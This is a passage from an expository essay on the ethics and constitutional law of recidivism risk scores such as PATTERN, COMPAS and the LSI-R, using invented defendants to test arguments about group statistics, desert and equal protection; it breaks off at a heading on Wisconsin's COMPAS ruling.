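The record of Cole's father fails the first condition. So does age, which supplies 28 of Pratt's 44 points. A defender of PATTERN could reply that youth differs from parentage because everyone is young once, so everyone bears the burden in turn. But PATTERN adds points for age only to people who are in prison while they are young, and Pratt cannot make up for them later.

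PATTERN meets the second condition because its points are public, but COMPAS fails it because its method is a trade secret. Critics of openness worry that people will manipulate whatever a tool measures, but Jorgensen answers that this does harm only when someone can easily change the predictor without changing what it predicts. Applicants who study for a law school admission test also get better at the reasoning that law schools want. Similarly, a prisoner who takes a course to lower his score has not cheated if the course makes him less likely to offend.

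The third condition is the hardest to meet. A medium-risk label might meet it if it got Pratt into a programme he wanted, but not if it only delayed his release, because the benefit would then go to the people he might have harmed. Jorgensen concludes that the conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail and in policing street crime, though some uses against white-collar crime might meet them. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, builds on Jorgensen's argument and concludes that predictive tools infringe the right even when they are fair and accurate.

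Jorgensen argues that a general reduction in crime cannot outweigh these burdens, because a benefit to some people cannot compensate others for their loss. The best reply is that future victims are separate people too. If dropping age from the score leads a board to release someone who then commits an assault, the victim has also been harmed by a policy that benefited others. A defender of Jorgensen could answer that the offender causes the assault while the state imposes the extra imprisonment, and that the state is more responsible for what it does than for what it fails to prevent. The dispute over her third condition depends largely on whether that distinction holds.

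### A right to be an exception

In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, the computer scientists Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue that an official should not assume that a rule built from data suits the person in front of them. Every such rule is wrong for some people, and nobody can identify them in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule. Cen and Raghavan therefore argue that, before inflicting serious harm, the official must be sufficiently confident that this person is not an exception.

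Cen and Raghavan distinguish two kinds of uncertainty that can undermine that confidence. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so the board can reduce it by learning more, for example about Reeve's meetings. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from things that nobody can know yet, such as whom Reeve will meet after his release. They imagine an official who must decide whether to confine a newborn for life, based on a forecast of whether the child will ever commit murder. Even if the forecast used everything knowable at birth, it would be far too uncertain to justify confinement.

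Cen and Raghavan add that extra detail can even increase uncertainty. This is the reference class problem again, since very few released prisoners match Reeve in every recorded fact and also ran a gambling meeting.

A decision can violate this right even when it is correct. If a court sentenced people by tossing a coin, it would wrong all of them, including those who happened to get the right sentence. This matters because a prisoner whom the board refuses to release can never prove that he would have stayed out of trouble, but he can show that the board had too little reason to rely on the rule in his case.

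Cen and Raghavan also give a reason to worry more about a tool's mistakes than a judge's. Human decision-makers differ, so a person misjudged by one may do better with the next, whereas a widely used algorithm repeats its mistake. If PATTERN gets Reeve's risk wrong, it will do so again at every reassessment in any federal prison, as long as his recorded facts stay the same.

It is less clear what the right does for Pratt, who has no reform to point to. Of every 100 men in his category, 41 are exceptions who will not reoffend, and the board can't tell which ones they are. If the board had to rule out that Pratt was one of them, it could never hold anyone because of a PATTERN score, since even in the high-risk category more than a fifth of the men did not reoffend. But Cen and Raghavan say that a rule can respect the right and still make mistakes, and that a person can't defeat a score merely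 by claiming to be an exception. They require something closer to the threshold rule with a heavy weight on false positives, together with a duty to look for evidence that the rule does not fit the person.

Jorgensen describes a view that makes the duty to look more definite. Some philosophers hold that officials need resilient confidence before they harm someone, meaning that new evidence would be unlikely to push their estimate below the threshold. Resilience differs from the margin of error around a group's rate. Pratt's 58.9% has a margin of about one percentage point, but a single conversation about a job or a grudge could move a reasonable estimate by 20 points. A board that has made inquiries and found nothing unusual has a more resilient estimate than one that has only the score, even if both estimates are 59%.

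### Convicting on a group's rate

Most people are reluctant to hold someone liable because of a group's rate, even when the rate is very high. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made the problem famous with an example about gatecrashers. In the version given in *Statistical evidence and individual litigants*, 1,000 spectators attend a football match for which only 100 tickets were sold. One spectator, Hatter, is sued for gatecrashing, and the only evidence is that nine in ten spectators did not pay. A civil court needs only to find that Hatter is more likely than not liable, yet finding him liable seems wrong, even though the same court would accept individual evidence with a one-in-ten chance of error. Ross notes that psychologists have also found this reluctance outside philosophy and call it the Wells effect.

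Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, describes a criminal case in which Tice and Simonson, acting independently, both shoot at a man they hate. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 95%, but few people would convict Tice of murder rather than attempted murder on that basis.

Thomson suggests that the missing ingredient is a causal connection between the evidence and the fact in dispute. She explains it with a road accident. A taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab. That proportion has no causal connection with this accident. Three other kinds of evidence would have one:

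- A witness says the taxi looked red. Its being red would explain why the witness thinks so.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, which turned into a drunken brawl. The party would explain the accident.
- A red taxi with an apparently drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on. The driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Statistics can pass this test too. If the racial makeup of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate might explain both that pattern and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant. Thomson also denies that the reason individualised evidence matters is that it makes guilt more probable, since eyewitnesses can be less reliable than statistics.

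The philosophers David Enoch and Levi Spectre and the legal scholar Talia Fisher proposed a different test, sensitivity, in 2012. Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the defendant been innocent. If Hatter had paid, the organisers would still have sold 100 tickets and counted 1,000 spectators, but an eyewitness would probably not have described him climbing the fence. They did not think sensitivity matters much to the law in itself, and gave a practical reason for caution about statistics. If courts held spectators liable because most of the crowd had not paid, buying a ticket would make a spectator no safer from a lawsuit.

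Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, offers counterexamples to both tests and argues that, under either one, a court could never convict an innocent person without being at fault. For instance, if proper evidence has to be an effect of the defendant's guilt, there can be no proper evidence against an innocent person, so every court that convicts one has broken the rule, however careful it was. Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, objects that the standard examples don't specify what the statistics are supposed to be evidence of.

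### From past crimes to future ones

The reasons for being reluctant to convict Hatter at 90% do not all apply equally to forecasts, even though at first sight that reluctance should be much stronger for Pratt at 59%.

A crime that has not happened cannot have caused any evidence, so there can be no equivalent of the witness who saw a red taxi. Thomson's other two kinds of evidence are still possible. Pratt's grudge might cause an offence, just as the party might have caused the accident. His criminal history resembles the second crash, because the same habits may explain both his past crimes and any future ones. So part of a risk score could count as individualised evidence on Thomson's test. This test does little to help Cole, because growing up with a father who broke the law might also cause her to offend.

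The sensitivity argument supports Reeve more clearly. Even if he is now certain never to offend again, his score is still 44, but an official who asked about his gambling might notice the difference. The argument about incentives applies differently to different items in a score, because points for disciplinary reports give prisoners a reason to behave, while nobody can change their age or a parent's record.

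Another standard example, the prison yard, suggests that people object to some uses of group rates but not to the rates themselves. Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard and one refuses, and no one can tell which one refused. Hardly anyone would convict a prisoner just because he was in the yard, although he is 99% likely to be guilty. Suppose instead that the warden learns that 99 of the 100 plan to attack a guard tomorrow. Few people would object if the warden kept all 100 in their cells for the day, though the innocent man would lose his exercise because of the same 99%. Keeping them there for a month would be harder to defend, and adding a year to every man's sentence would look much like convicting them all.

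People seem to object less to acting on a group's rate when the burden is small and carries no blame. A critic can fairly reply that most of the men in the yard have already done wrong by planning the attack, while the 59% describes what other men did after their release. The comparison also uses a far higher probability than any risk tool provides. It shows only that a rate that is not enough to convict someone may still justify a lesser restriction.

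Duff's presumption still fully protects someone awaiting trial, which counts against detaining them on a group's rate, but detention before trial does not officially blame them for anything. A convicted defendant has lost the presumption, but a longer sentence does express blame, and if a group's rate lengthens the sentence, part of that blame rests on what other people did. The analogy with trials is therefore strongest when a score lengthens a sentence. It is weaker when a parole board uses a score to decide on release within a sentence that the court has already justified by the crime.

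### Inputs, overrides and appeals

A court or parole board could satisfy most versions of the right while using a risk tool, but each version requires something different:

| What the right demands | Compatible with a risk tool? | What officials would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| No generalising | No | Make no forecast at all |
| All relevant information | Yes | Record more facts and consider those the form omits |
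| Weight for people's own choices | Yes | Look for evidence of reform and let it change the result |
| A fair share of burdens | Rarely | Publish the points, drop predictors people can't control, and compensate those who bear the cost |
| Room for exceptions | Yes, if some mistakes are acceptable | Justify the tool beforehand, inquire into each case and allow appeals |

The simplest remedy is to add inputs. If the prison service approved Reeve's meeting as a programme, the meeting would lower his score. But a points system can only use facts that its developers thought of and had enough data on, and they can't foresee every way people change. Cen and Raghavan note that a judge can consider a new kind of fact as soon as someone mentions it.

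An override lets officials consider such facts, but it also leaves room for poor judgment, as it did with most of the bail judges whom Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied. Officials could limit such errors by departing from a score only for a specific fact that the form omits, and by recording that fact. Reeve's reform would qualify, unlike a general impression that he is sincere. A court that gives priority to avoiding false positives could also allow departures only in the prisoner's favour, though it would then have to ignore Pratt's grudge.

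Neither remedy helps a prisoner whose board never asks. Cen and Raghavan therefore suggest letting people challenge a decision afterwards, through a three-stage procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. Reeve would first have to show that the board failed to assess the harm of its decision, relied on a rule that used too little information about him, or did not properly account for uncertainty. The board could answer that doing better would have taken significant resources or done disproportionate harm to others. Reeve could then win by proposing a procedure without those drawbacks, such as a ten-minute interview before any refusal of release.

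This places more of the burden on the state than it now bears in many cases. When Eric Loomis challenged the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that he could have denied or explained the information in the report. Cen and Raghavan object that an individual defendant cannot check such a tool. Under their procedure, prisoners would still need to know which facts the board had used, and would often need help to argue the case. Singh and Castillo's lowest-score rule requires no action from prisoners, but it helps them only where equally accurate models disagree.

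An override or an appeal would do little for Cole, whose score contains no error and leaves out nothing she wants the judge to know. The state can answer her complaint only by deleting the item about her parents. Petersilia and Turner's results suggest that this may reduce accuracy only slightly, though each state would have to test it on its own defendants.

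## Objections that would remain if prediction were perfect

If a court had a tool that was never wrong about who would reoffend, every score would be 0% or 100%, including Owen Pratt's, which is now 59%. The AUC would be 1, and there would be no false positives. Premise 2, that a group rate gives no precise estimate for this defendant, would no longer matter, so any remaining objection would have to concern something other than precision.

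The imaginary tool has to forecast crimes rather than arrests, because arrests depend on the behaviour of the police as well as the defendant's. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues criticise basing decisions about individuals on machine-learning predictions of what they will do. They argue, among other things, that arrest data are probably biased against Black people, partly because of over-policing.

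### Punishment for a crime that has not happened

Holder objected to sentences that rest on "the possibility of a future crime that has not taken place". A perfect tool would turn the possibility into a certainty, but the crime would still not have taken place.

Retributivists would accept Holder's conclusion because they hold that the state may punish people only as much as they deserve. On their view, what people deserve depends on what they have done and how far they were to blame for it. Pratt has not committed the crime that the tool forecasts, so the forecast cannot justify adding any time to his sentence. If prison prevents the crime, he will have served extra time for something that never happened. Some critics whom Starr cites compare risk-based sentencing to the film *Minority Report*, in which the government punishes people for crimes they have yet to commit.

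A better forecast could strengthen one objection. Eidelson's agency condition requires a prediction to leave a person room to choose differently, and a 59% risk leaves that room more obviously than a certainty does. A defender of prediction could answer that knowing what Pratt will choose does not make him choose it.

The retributive argument applies to judges' predictions as well as to formulas. Bernard Harcourt, a critic of prediction in criminal justice, wants decisions to be "blind to predictions of future dangerousness", whoever makes them. John Monahan, an expert on violence risk assessment, supports statistical prediction in settings such as confining dangerous psychiatric patients. But he thinks the central question at sentencing is blame, so judges should consider only those risk factors that also bear on blame, namely past and present crimes. Williamson's *As Congress Considers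 Sentencing Reform, What is the Role of Risk?* describes an article in which Monahan and Jennifer Skeem warn against confusing risk with blame.

Defenders of risk-based sentencing reply that criminal justice has always been concerned with future conduct. A court that imprisons someone partly to prevent him from committing more crimes (incapacitation) is relying on a prediction, because incapacitating a person who would never reoffend prevents no crime. Parole boards have always had to judge what a prisoner will do after release. In *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011), Slobogin discusses indeterminate sentencing, in which release depends on regular reviews of the person's risk.

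Retributivists can answer that a long-standing practice may still be unjust. But ignoring forecasts also does harm. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, was revising its influential Model Penal Code when Starr wrote. It warned in its commentary that a system that ignores reasonably accurate forecasts "knowingly permits victimizations in the community that could have been avoided". With a perfect tool, a judge who released Pratt at the end of a deserved sentence would know that Pratt was going to offend again. Ignoring risk can also harm offenders. Slobogin (2024) notes that in American states with fixed sentences, even low-risk offenders often receive long prison terms.

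The usual compromise is limiting retributivism, developed by the criminologist Norval Morris. Morris thought nobody can say exactly how much punishment a crime deserves, only that some punishments are clearly too much. Within the range that is "not undeserved", a judge may consider other aims, including the risk of reoffending. Suppose a fraud like Pratt's deserves between two and five years. If a perfect tool showed that Pratt would reoffend and another fraudster would not, the judge could give Pratt five years and the other man two, but no forecast could justify giving Pratt more than five.

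*Assessing Risk* reports that most approaches to risk assessment in sentencing have adopted some form of this theory. They do not all define the range the same way. *Assessing Risk* describes Morris's range as having only an upper limit, which would allow a judge to release a harmless fraudster at once. The Model Penal Code forbids any punishment outside a range proportionate to the crime, which suggests a lower limit too.

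The compromise answers the retributivist less fully as the range widens. Lewis (2022), in *Risk-Based Sentencing and the Principles of Punishment*, points out that supporters allow ranges wide enough for people convicted of similar crimes to receive very different sentences. If a fraud like Pratt's deserved anything from two to ten years, the forecast could account for eight years of a ten-year sentence. Better data cannot settle how wide the range should be, because that is a judgment about what people deserve.

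### Traits a person did not choose

Holder also objected to basing sentences on "unchangeable factors that a person cannot control", such as education and neighbourhood. People can change some of these, including education, and PATTERN takes two points off for a high school diploma. His examples most clearly share a link to poverty. Using such facts might be wrong for at least three reasons: the person did not choose them, using them adds to the burdens of people who are already poor, or the state insults people by using them.

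A perfect tool would remove part of the problem. At present, a poor defendant who will never reoffend may get a high score because other poor people reoffended. A perfect tool would give him a low score. It would also end a dispute about statistical fairness. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect calibrated tool cannot give both the same false positive rate. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, note that the conflict between accuracy and equal error rates disappears if a tool classifies everyone correctly.

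A perfect tool would still flag a larger share of the group that reoffends more. Suppose that 60 of every 100 poor defendants will reoffend, and 30 of every 100 rich ones. The tool would make no mistakes about either group, but it would flag the poor at twice the rate. If judges used it to decide who went to prison, the extra imprisonment would fall mostly on people who are already imprisoned the most. Starr cites a 2009 study that found high school dropouts 47 times as likely to be behind bars as college graduates. She also cites research on how removing so many men from the same neighbourhoods affects marriage and community life.

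Age is a good test of whether it is wrong to base a sentence on facts the defendant did not choose. Nobody chooses their age, yet it strongly predicts reoffending. In Missouri, a defendant under 22 scored three points worse than one over 45, the same gap as between an unemployed dropout and an employed graduate. But few people object when judges are lenient with young offenders, as judges in Virginia were, although those offenders have done nothing to earn it. Most people therefore accept that a sentence may depend on something the defendant did not choose.

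A critic could reply that facts a defendant did not choose may be used to shorten a sentence but never to lengthen it. That rule is hard to apply consistently, because if young offenders get shorter sentences, older offenders, who did not choose their age either, serve longer for the same crime. Lack of control therefore cannot fully explain the objection to using such facts.

The link with disadvantage explains more. Starr observes that youth is not much of a social disadvantage, and that "everyone has it and then loses it". Taken alone, youth is less troubling than poverty as a risk factor. But Starr objects to combining it with sex and poverty, because the people who get points for all three are mostly poor young men of colour.

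The third explanation concerns what the state expresses by its choice of factors. In Starr's view, a state that uses a tool that adds points for poverty tells judges that "poor people should get longer sentences because they are poor". Officials could defend this only by saying that the poor are dangerous, which would confirm many people's suspicion that the courts favour the rich. Pennsylvania's tool, as Starr described it in 2014, gave extra points for Philadelphia County and for the county that includes Pittsburgh, while rural counties counted as the lowest risk. Residents of those cities could easily infer that the state considers them more dangerous because of where they live. Adding points for being 20 sends a much milder message, since the tool's designers were once 20.

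A perfect tool that used poverty as an input would still count poverty as a reason for suspicion. That message would be weaker than with an imperfect tool, because the perfect tool would clear every poor person who was not going to offend.

In sentencing, adding risk points for youth also conflicts with the usual practice of treating youth as a reason for leniency. Starr notes that mental illness and social disadvantage, too, often raise a risk score while also being reasons for leniency. Counting age is easier to defend in bail and parole decisions than in sentencing, because those decisions are not meant to measure blame. Counting poverty is harder to defend in all of these decisions, because it still places an extra burden on poor defendants and insults them.

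If dropping a disputed item reduces accuracy only slightly, as Petersilia and Turner's results suggest, there is little reason to keep it. If the loss is large, the data cannot show whether the added accuracy justifies using the item.

### Risk and the effect of a sentence

Starr raises another objection that perfect prediction would not answer. A judge choosing between prison and probation needs to know how the choice will affect the defendant's future crimes. A risk score does not measure this effect, because it is based on the records of people who received all kinds of sentences.

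A correct forecast can still mislead a decision-maker if the outcome depends on how people are already being treated. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. The prediction was correct because doctors had been sending these patients to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model to give them less care would have removed the reason for their low risk.

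Starr divides the effect of prison into two parts. While people are locked up, they cannot commit crimes outside. After release, they may offend less because they fear going back or because a prison programme helped them, or they may offend more because they have lost a job and made criminal friends. Risk is a reasonable guide to the first part, since locking up someone who would commit many crimes prevents more of them. Starr sees no reason to expect risk to predict how prison changes a person's offending after release.

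Here is an invented example with two defendants convicted of the same crime. Leon Marsh is 22 and Victor Hale is 50. A perfect tool forecasts all the crimes each would commit over the next ten years, both on probation and after a year in prison:

| | Marsh | Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes over ten years on probation | 8 | 4 |
| Crimes that a year in prison prevents during that year | 2 | 1 |
| Change in later crimes because of prison | +1 | −1 |
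| Crimes over ten years with a year in prison | 7 | 2 |
| **Crimes prevented by prison** | **1** | **2** |

Marsh is twice as risky as Hale, but imprisoning him prevents half as many crimes. The two men will commit 11 crimes between them if the court imprisons only Marsh, and 10 if it imprisons only Hale.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out the difference as two rules. Write *C*₀ for the crimes a person will commit if left free, *C*₁ for the crimes they will commit if imprisoned, and *t* for the threshold. Applied to prison, the rules are:

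- choosing by risk: imprison if *C*₀ > *t*
- choosing by effect: imprison if *C*₀ − *C*₁ > *t*

The rules agree if prison prevents every crime, because *C*₁ is then zero for everyone. The threshold rule for the VRAG patients relied on this assumption, which is nearly true for very long sentences. Ten years in prison would prevent all eight of Marsh's crimes outside and all four of Hale's, so risk would be the right basis for the decision. But Starr reports that the median prison or jail term for felonies in state courts was 17 months in 2006. For someone on the borderline between prison and probation, a court has to weigh the crimes prevented by a few months in prison against effects that may last for decades.

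Liu and colleagues use an umbrella to explain when prediction is enough. Someone deciding whether to carry one needs only a weather forecast, because the umbrella keeps off the rain and does not change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug will do to this patient. Wang and colleagues looked for real decisions like the umbrella one and found none, though they noted that keeping people locked up fits the prediction approach better than rehabilitation does.

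The best evidence on the effects of prison comes from studies that take advantage of chance, such as the random assignment of defendants to strict or lenient judges. In Starr's summary, these studies find fairly consistently that longer sentences reduce later offending on average, though the benefit shrinks and eventually disappears as sentences lengthen. A study by Ilyana Kuziemko found that the effect was much stronger for older offenders, and that more time in prison slightly increased reoffending among younger ones.

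Starr infers that the tools may be counting age in the wrong direction. That goes a little too far, because Kuziemko's result covers only what people do after release. Imprisoning younger offenders probably also prevents more crime while they are held. Studies of that effect usually report larger figures than studies of behaviour after release, although Starr warns that the two are hard to compare. Kuziemko's result still shows that a sentence can have less effect on a higher-risk person than on a lower-risk one, as with Marsh and Hale.

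Defendants with the same risk can also respond differently to supervision. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, for a time used PSA scores to recommend which defendants should get supervised release, including electronic monitoring, while they awaited trial. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants, so the scores were of some use. But the estimated effect varied considerably by race among people at the same risk level, and it was larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and Hispanic ones. A rule based on risk alone would put some people under surveillance for little benefit. Liu and colleagues consider these estimates too preliminary to support firm policy conclusions.

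Liu and colleagues also give reasons for choosing people by risk anyway. Researchers can estimate risk more easily than the effect of a decision, and officials may believe people who pose more danger deserve closer attention. Liu and colleagues want officials who hold that belief to defend it as a moral position instead of assuming it is efficient.

Barabas and colleagues would change the purpose of the tools to helping officials work out what is driving a person's offending and what would reduce it. Many modern tools already include "needs", such as work and drug use, that a programme might change. But developers choose these items with the same regression methods they use for fixed facts, and a fact that predicts crime may not cause it. In one example from Barabas and colleagues, heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to more arrests and also makes residents resent the police. Resentment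 then predicts arrest, but a course that reduced resentment would not change the policing or the arrests.

PATTERN's treatment of programmes has a similar weakness. Pratt's score is three points lower because prisoners who complete approved programmes reoffend less. The programmes may have changed them, or prisoners who were already less likely to reoffend may finish them more often. Experiments could distinguish these explanations, but Barabas and colleagues cite a survey which found that only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice measures in the United States used random assignment.

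A different kind of data could therefore meet this objection. Starr's requirements include a method that isolates the effect of the sentence, separate estimates for each trait in the tool, and a test in the place where judges will use the tool. She suggests following people for eight or ten years to study the effect of even a first year in prison. In 2014 she was not optimistic that researchers would manage this soon.

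A tool that worked perfectly in this way would create a new problem of fairness. It would send Hale to prison and leave Marsh free, because prison would do Hale more good. As Starr puts it, offenders might be "penalized for not being incorrigible". Hale and Marsh committed the same crime, so a retributivist would object to this at least as strongly as to sentencing by risk.

### Scores that can only shorten a sentence

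Some reformers want courts to use risk scores only to reduce punishment. A low-risk offender might get probation instead of prison, while a high-risk one would serve the sentence he would have received without the score. PATTERN already works somewhat like this, since Pratt's medium rating can delay his release but cannot keep him in prison beyond the term the court set.

This partly answers the desert objection. If five years is a deserved sentence for Pratt's fraud, he has no complaint about desert when he serves all of it. He may still complain that another man who committed the same crime leaves after four years because of a forecast.

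Starr doubts that courts would keep to a policy of using only low scores. Judges may find it hard to ignore a high score once they have seen it. The court could withhold the score until the judge has chosen a provisional sentence, but a judge who knows that a reduction may follow could start with a longer one. Prosecutors could work out many of the scores themselves and push for longer sentences for high-risk defendants. Researchers could test these worries by comparing sentences before and after a state adopts such a policy.

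Starr's other reasons would apply even if every judge followed the rule. The reductions would go mainly to people with jobs, education and stable families, giving the privileged what she calls "special exceptions". In Missouri, where the best possible score was 7, an unemployed 20-year-old dropout could not score above 1, even with no criminal record and a minor offence. Prison populations grew partly because most voters had little reason to expect that they or their families would be locked up, and Starr fears that sparing low-risk offenders would give those voters even less reason to care.

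A perfect tool would help that 20-year-old if she was not going to reoffend. Lewis goes further and argues that the policy would be unjust even if courts had reliable information about every offender's individual risk and used it only to shorten sentences. Lewis starts from limiting retributivism and argues in five steps:

1. Nobody knows exactly how much punishment an offender deserves, which is why the theory allows a range.
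2. For the same reason, nobody can be sure that existing sentencing guidelines stay within the range.
3. Punishing people more than they deserve is much worse than punishing them less.
4. Social and economic disadvantage reduces a person's responsibility for most crimes.
5. Officials should therefore give reductions first to the most disadvantaged offenders, who are also the likeliest to reoffend.

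Much of the argument depends on the fourth step. Someone who thinks a poor thief and a rich one are equally to blame has no reason to favour the poor one, although the other steps would still support shorter sentences for everyone.

The obvious objection is that releasing the riskiest people early will lead to more crime. Lewis replies that the usual estimates exaggerate how much crime prison prevents, because they leave out crimes committed inside prison, the new offenders who replace those locked up, and the damage that mass imprisonment does to poor neighbourhoods. Researchers can investigate all three effects. If they are large, Lewis's policy might cause little extra crime, but if they are small, a legislature that adopted it would have to accept some extra victims to punish disadvantaged people less.

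## Group data and individual defendants in the law

American defendants can challenge a risk score on two main constitutional grounds. The Fourteenth Amendment's equal protection clause limits a state's power to treat people differently because of traits such as sex. Due process requires fair procedures and a sentence based on accurate information. Starr's constitutional argument relies mainly on equal protection, but neither of the two best-known state rulings on risk scores decided an equal protection claim.

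### True generalisations that the Supreme Court rejected

Oklahoma once let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended the law with figures from a study: police had arrested 2% of young men for drunk driving, but 0.18% of young women. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck the law down, dismissing such figures as "loose-fitting generalities concerning the drinking tendencies of aggregate groups".

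By the standards of risk tools, sex was a fairly good predictor in that study. If the study covered equal numbers of men and women, predicting arrest from sex alone would give an AUC of about 0.71, as high as many recidivism tools achieve. But 98% of the young men had no such arrest, and sex would account for less than 1% of the variation in who was arrested.

Starr places *Craig* among several cases in which the Court rejected a generalisation about men and women that had evidence behind it:

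| Case | Generalisation | Support for it | What the Court struck down |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weinberger v. Wiesenfeld* (1975) | Wives depend on their husbands' income | Usually true at the time | A benefit rule that assumed it |
| *Craig v. Boren* (1976) | Young men drive drunk more often | 2% arrested, against 0.18% of women | A higher drinking age for men |
| *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978) | Women live longer than men | Both sides accepted it | Higher pension contributions for women |
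| *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) | Men and women vote differently on juries in sexual assault cases | Many studies | Lawyers' exclusion of jurors by sex |
| *United States v. Virginia* (1996) | Most women would not choose a military college's harsh training | The Court assumed it was true | The college's refusal to admit women |

*Manhart* comes closest to the problem with risk scores. The Los Angeles water and power department charged female employees more for their pensions because women, on average, would draw them for longer. The average was correct, and nobody could have identified the women who would die early. The Court ruled for the women because an employer may not treat someone as merely a member of a class, even when the generalisation about the class is true. The ruling interprets a federal law on job discrimination, not the Constitution, although Justice Sandra Day O'Connor later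 cited it in a dissent about equal protection.

Starr argues that risk tools that count sex fail the test in *United States v. Virginia*. Under that test, a state that classifies people by sex needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification". The classification must substantially advance an important goal, and it cannot rely on "overbroad generalizations" about men and women. Starr says supporters defend the tools only with statistical generalisations. Even if a court were willing to accept a very strong statistical link, she adds, the tools predict individual behaviour too weakly to qualify. The Court accepted a difference between the sexes in *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), a case about the citizenship of children born abroad to unmarried parents, but that difference was the physical fact that mothers give birth.

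These cases do not create a general right against the use of group statistics. A state can set one blood-alcohol limit for all drivers without testing how well each one drives after a drink. Courts also let states classify people by age or marital status if the rule has a rational basis. Owen Pratt could therefore cite *Craig* against PATTERN's separate scales for men and women, but it would not help him against the 28 points for his age.

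Nina Cole, whose score is higher because her father has a criminal record, would need a court to extend the doctrine. Starr thinks a court plausibly could. Courts already look closely at rules that disadvantage people born outside marriage, and a parent's criminal record is equally outside a child's control and also carries a stigma.

Starr wants courts to demand a strong justification whenever a sentence depends on who someone is instead of what they did, because prison takes away almost every basic liberty. She accepts that lower courts cannot adopt this approach now, because the Supreme Court reasoned in *Chapman v. United States* (1991) that a convicted person has no fundamental right to a sentence below the legal maximum.

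### Poverty as evidence of danger

Courts usually defer to governments that treat people differently by wealth, but criminal cases are an exception. In *Bearden v. Georgia* (1983), a trial court had revoked a man's probation and imprisoned him because he could not pay a fine and restitution. Georgia argued that his poverty made him more likely to commit further crimes, and cited several studies linking poverty with crime. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the probationer. It said if someone had genuinely tried to pay, the state could not imprison him by "lumping him together with other poor persons and thereby classifying him as dangerous".

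Starr considers this a direct rejection of what a risk tool does when it adds points for unemployment or a lack of education. In *Bearden*, the Court set aside its standard categories of review and called for a careful inquiry into the interest at stake, how far the rule affects it, how well the rule serves its purpose, and whether alternatives exist. Under that approach, weak predictions would count against a tool, as would evidence that it predicts about as well without the poverty items.

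Defenders of the tools can read *Bearden* more narrowly. The case concerned a man who had tried to pay, and the Court said that a sentencing judge may consider a defendant's whole background, including employment history and finances. Starr answers that the Court allowed this so that poor offenders would not escape punishment when they could not pay a fine, whereas a risk tool uses the same facts to increase their punishment.

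Lower courts have disagreed about a related question, whether a judge may impose a harsher sentence because the defendant cannot pay restitution. An Idaho appeals court allowed this in 2009, but the federal appeals court for the western states overturned a sentence imposed on that basis in 2011.

### One factor among many

The most common defence of risk scores in court is that a score is only one factor. Oklahoma's law depended on sex alone, whereas a sentencing judge sees a score that combines sex with many other facts, and weighs it against the crime, the defendant's record and everything else said at the hearing.

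Starr concedes that this might help a state show that its policy goes no further than necessary. But she points out that the tools are meant for judges to use, and that when judges do use them, sentences will differ systematically between groups. Suppose a man and a woman have identical records and commit identical crimes, and a tool gives the man a higher score because of his sex. Courts have a reason to order scores only if they sometimes change sentences, and in that case some men will serve longer than women who are otherwise the same. The other factors make this rarer and make it harder for any one man to prove that it happened to him.

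Another defence is that ignoring sex would be unfair to women, because a tool that pooled men and women would overestimate women's risk. Starr replies that Oklahoma could have made the same argument, because raising the drinking age for everyone would have restricted young women for a danger that came almost entirely from young men. The Court still struck down the state's law, which relied on accurate figures to favour women.

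### Indiana's ruling on the LSI-R

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department scored him 41 on the LSI-R, which put him in the high-risk category, and a second questionnaire indicated that he probably had a substance dependence disorder. The judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, two of them suspended.

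Malenchik argued that the judge should not have considered the scores. He relied on *Rhodes v. State* (2008), in which an Indiana appeals court wrote that a standard scoring model "undercuts the trial court's responsibility to craft an appropriate, individualized sentence". All five justices of the Indiana Supreme Court rejected that view in *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010). They considered the research on such tools strong enough for sentencing, where the ordinary rules of evidence do not apply, and held that scores can help a judge fit a sentence to the person.

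The justices also rejected Malenchik's complaint that the LSI-R discriminates by counting family problems and economic status, noting that Indiana law already requires probation officers to report those facts to the judge before sentencing. That reasoning rebuts the claim that judges should never hear about a defendant's poverty, but it does not address Starr's equal protection argument, which concerns a state that adds points for poverty because poor people as a group reoffend more.

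The ruling also bars judges from treating a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or using it to set the overall length of a sentence. One reason is that the LSI-R includes a probation officer's opinions, such as whether someone's work or family life needs improvement, and the judge may disagree with them. Judges may use scores to decide whether to suspend part of a sentence, what conditions of probation to set and which treatment to order. They may also ignore the scores. In another ruling, summarised by the Indiana Office of Court Services (2010), the justices found no error when a trial judge disregarded a defendant's LSI-R score.

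The distinction between the length of a sentence and how someone serves it matters less than it seems. Malenchik's six-year sentence meant at most four years in prison, because the judge suspended the other two. If a judge refuses to suspend those two years because of a high score, the defendant may spend two more years in prison on the same six-year sentence. An Indiana judge could not use Cole's score to lengthen her sentence, but could use it to refuse to suspend part of the sentence, and the score would still include her father's record.

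### Wisconsin's ruling on COMPAS

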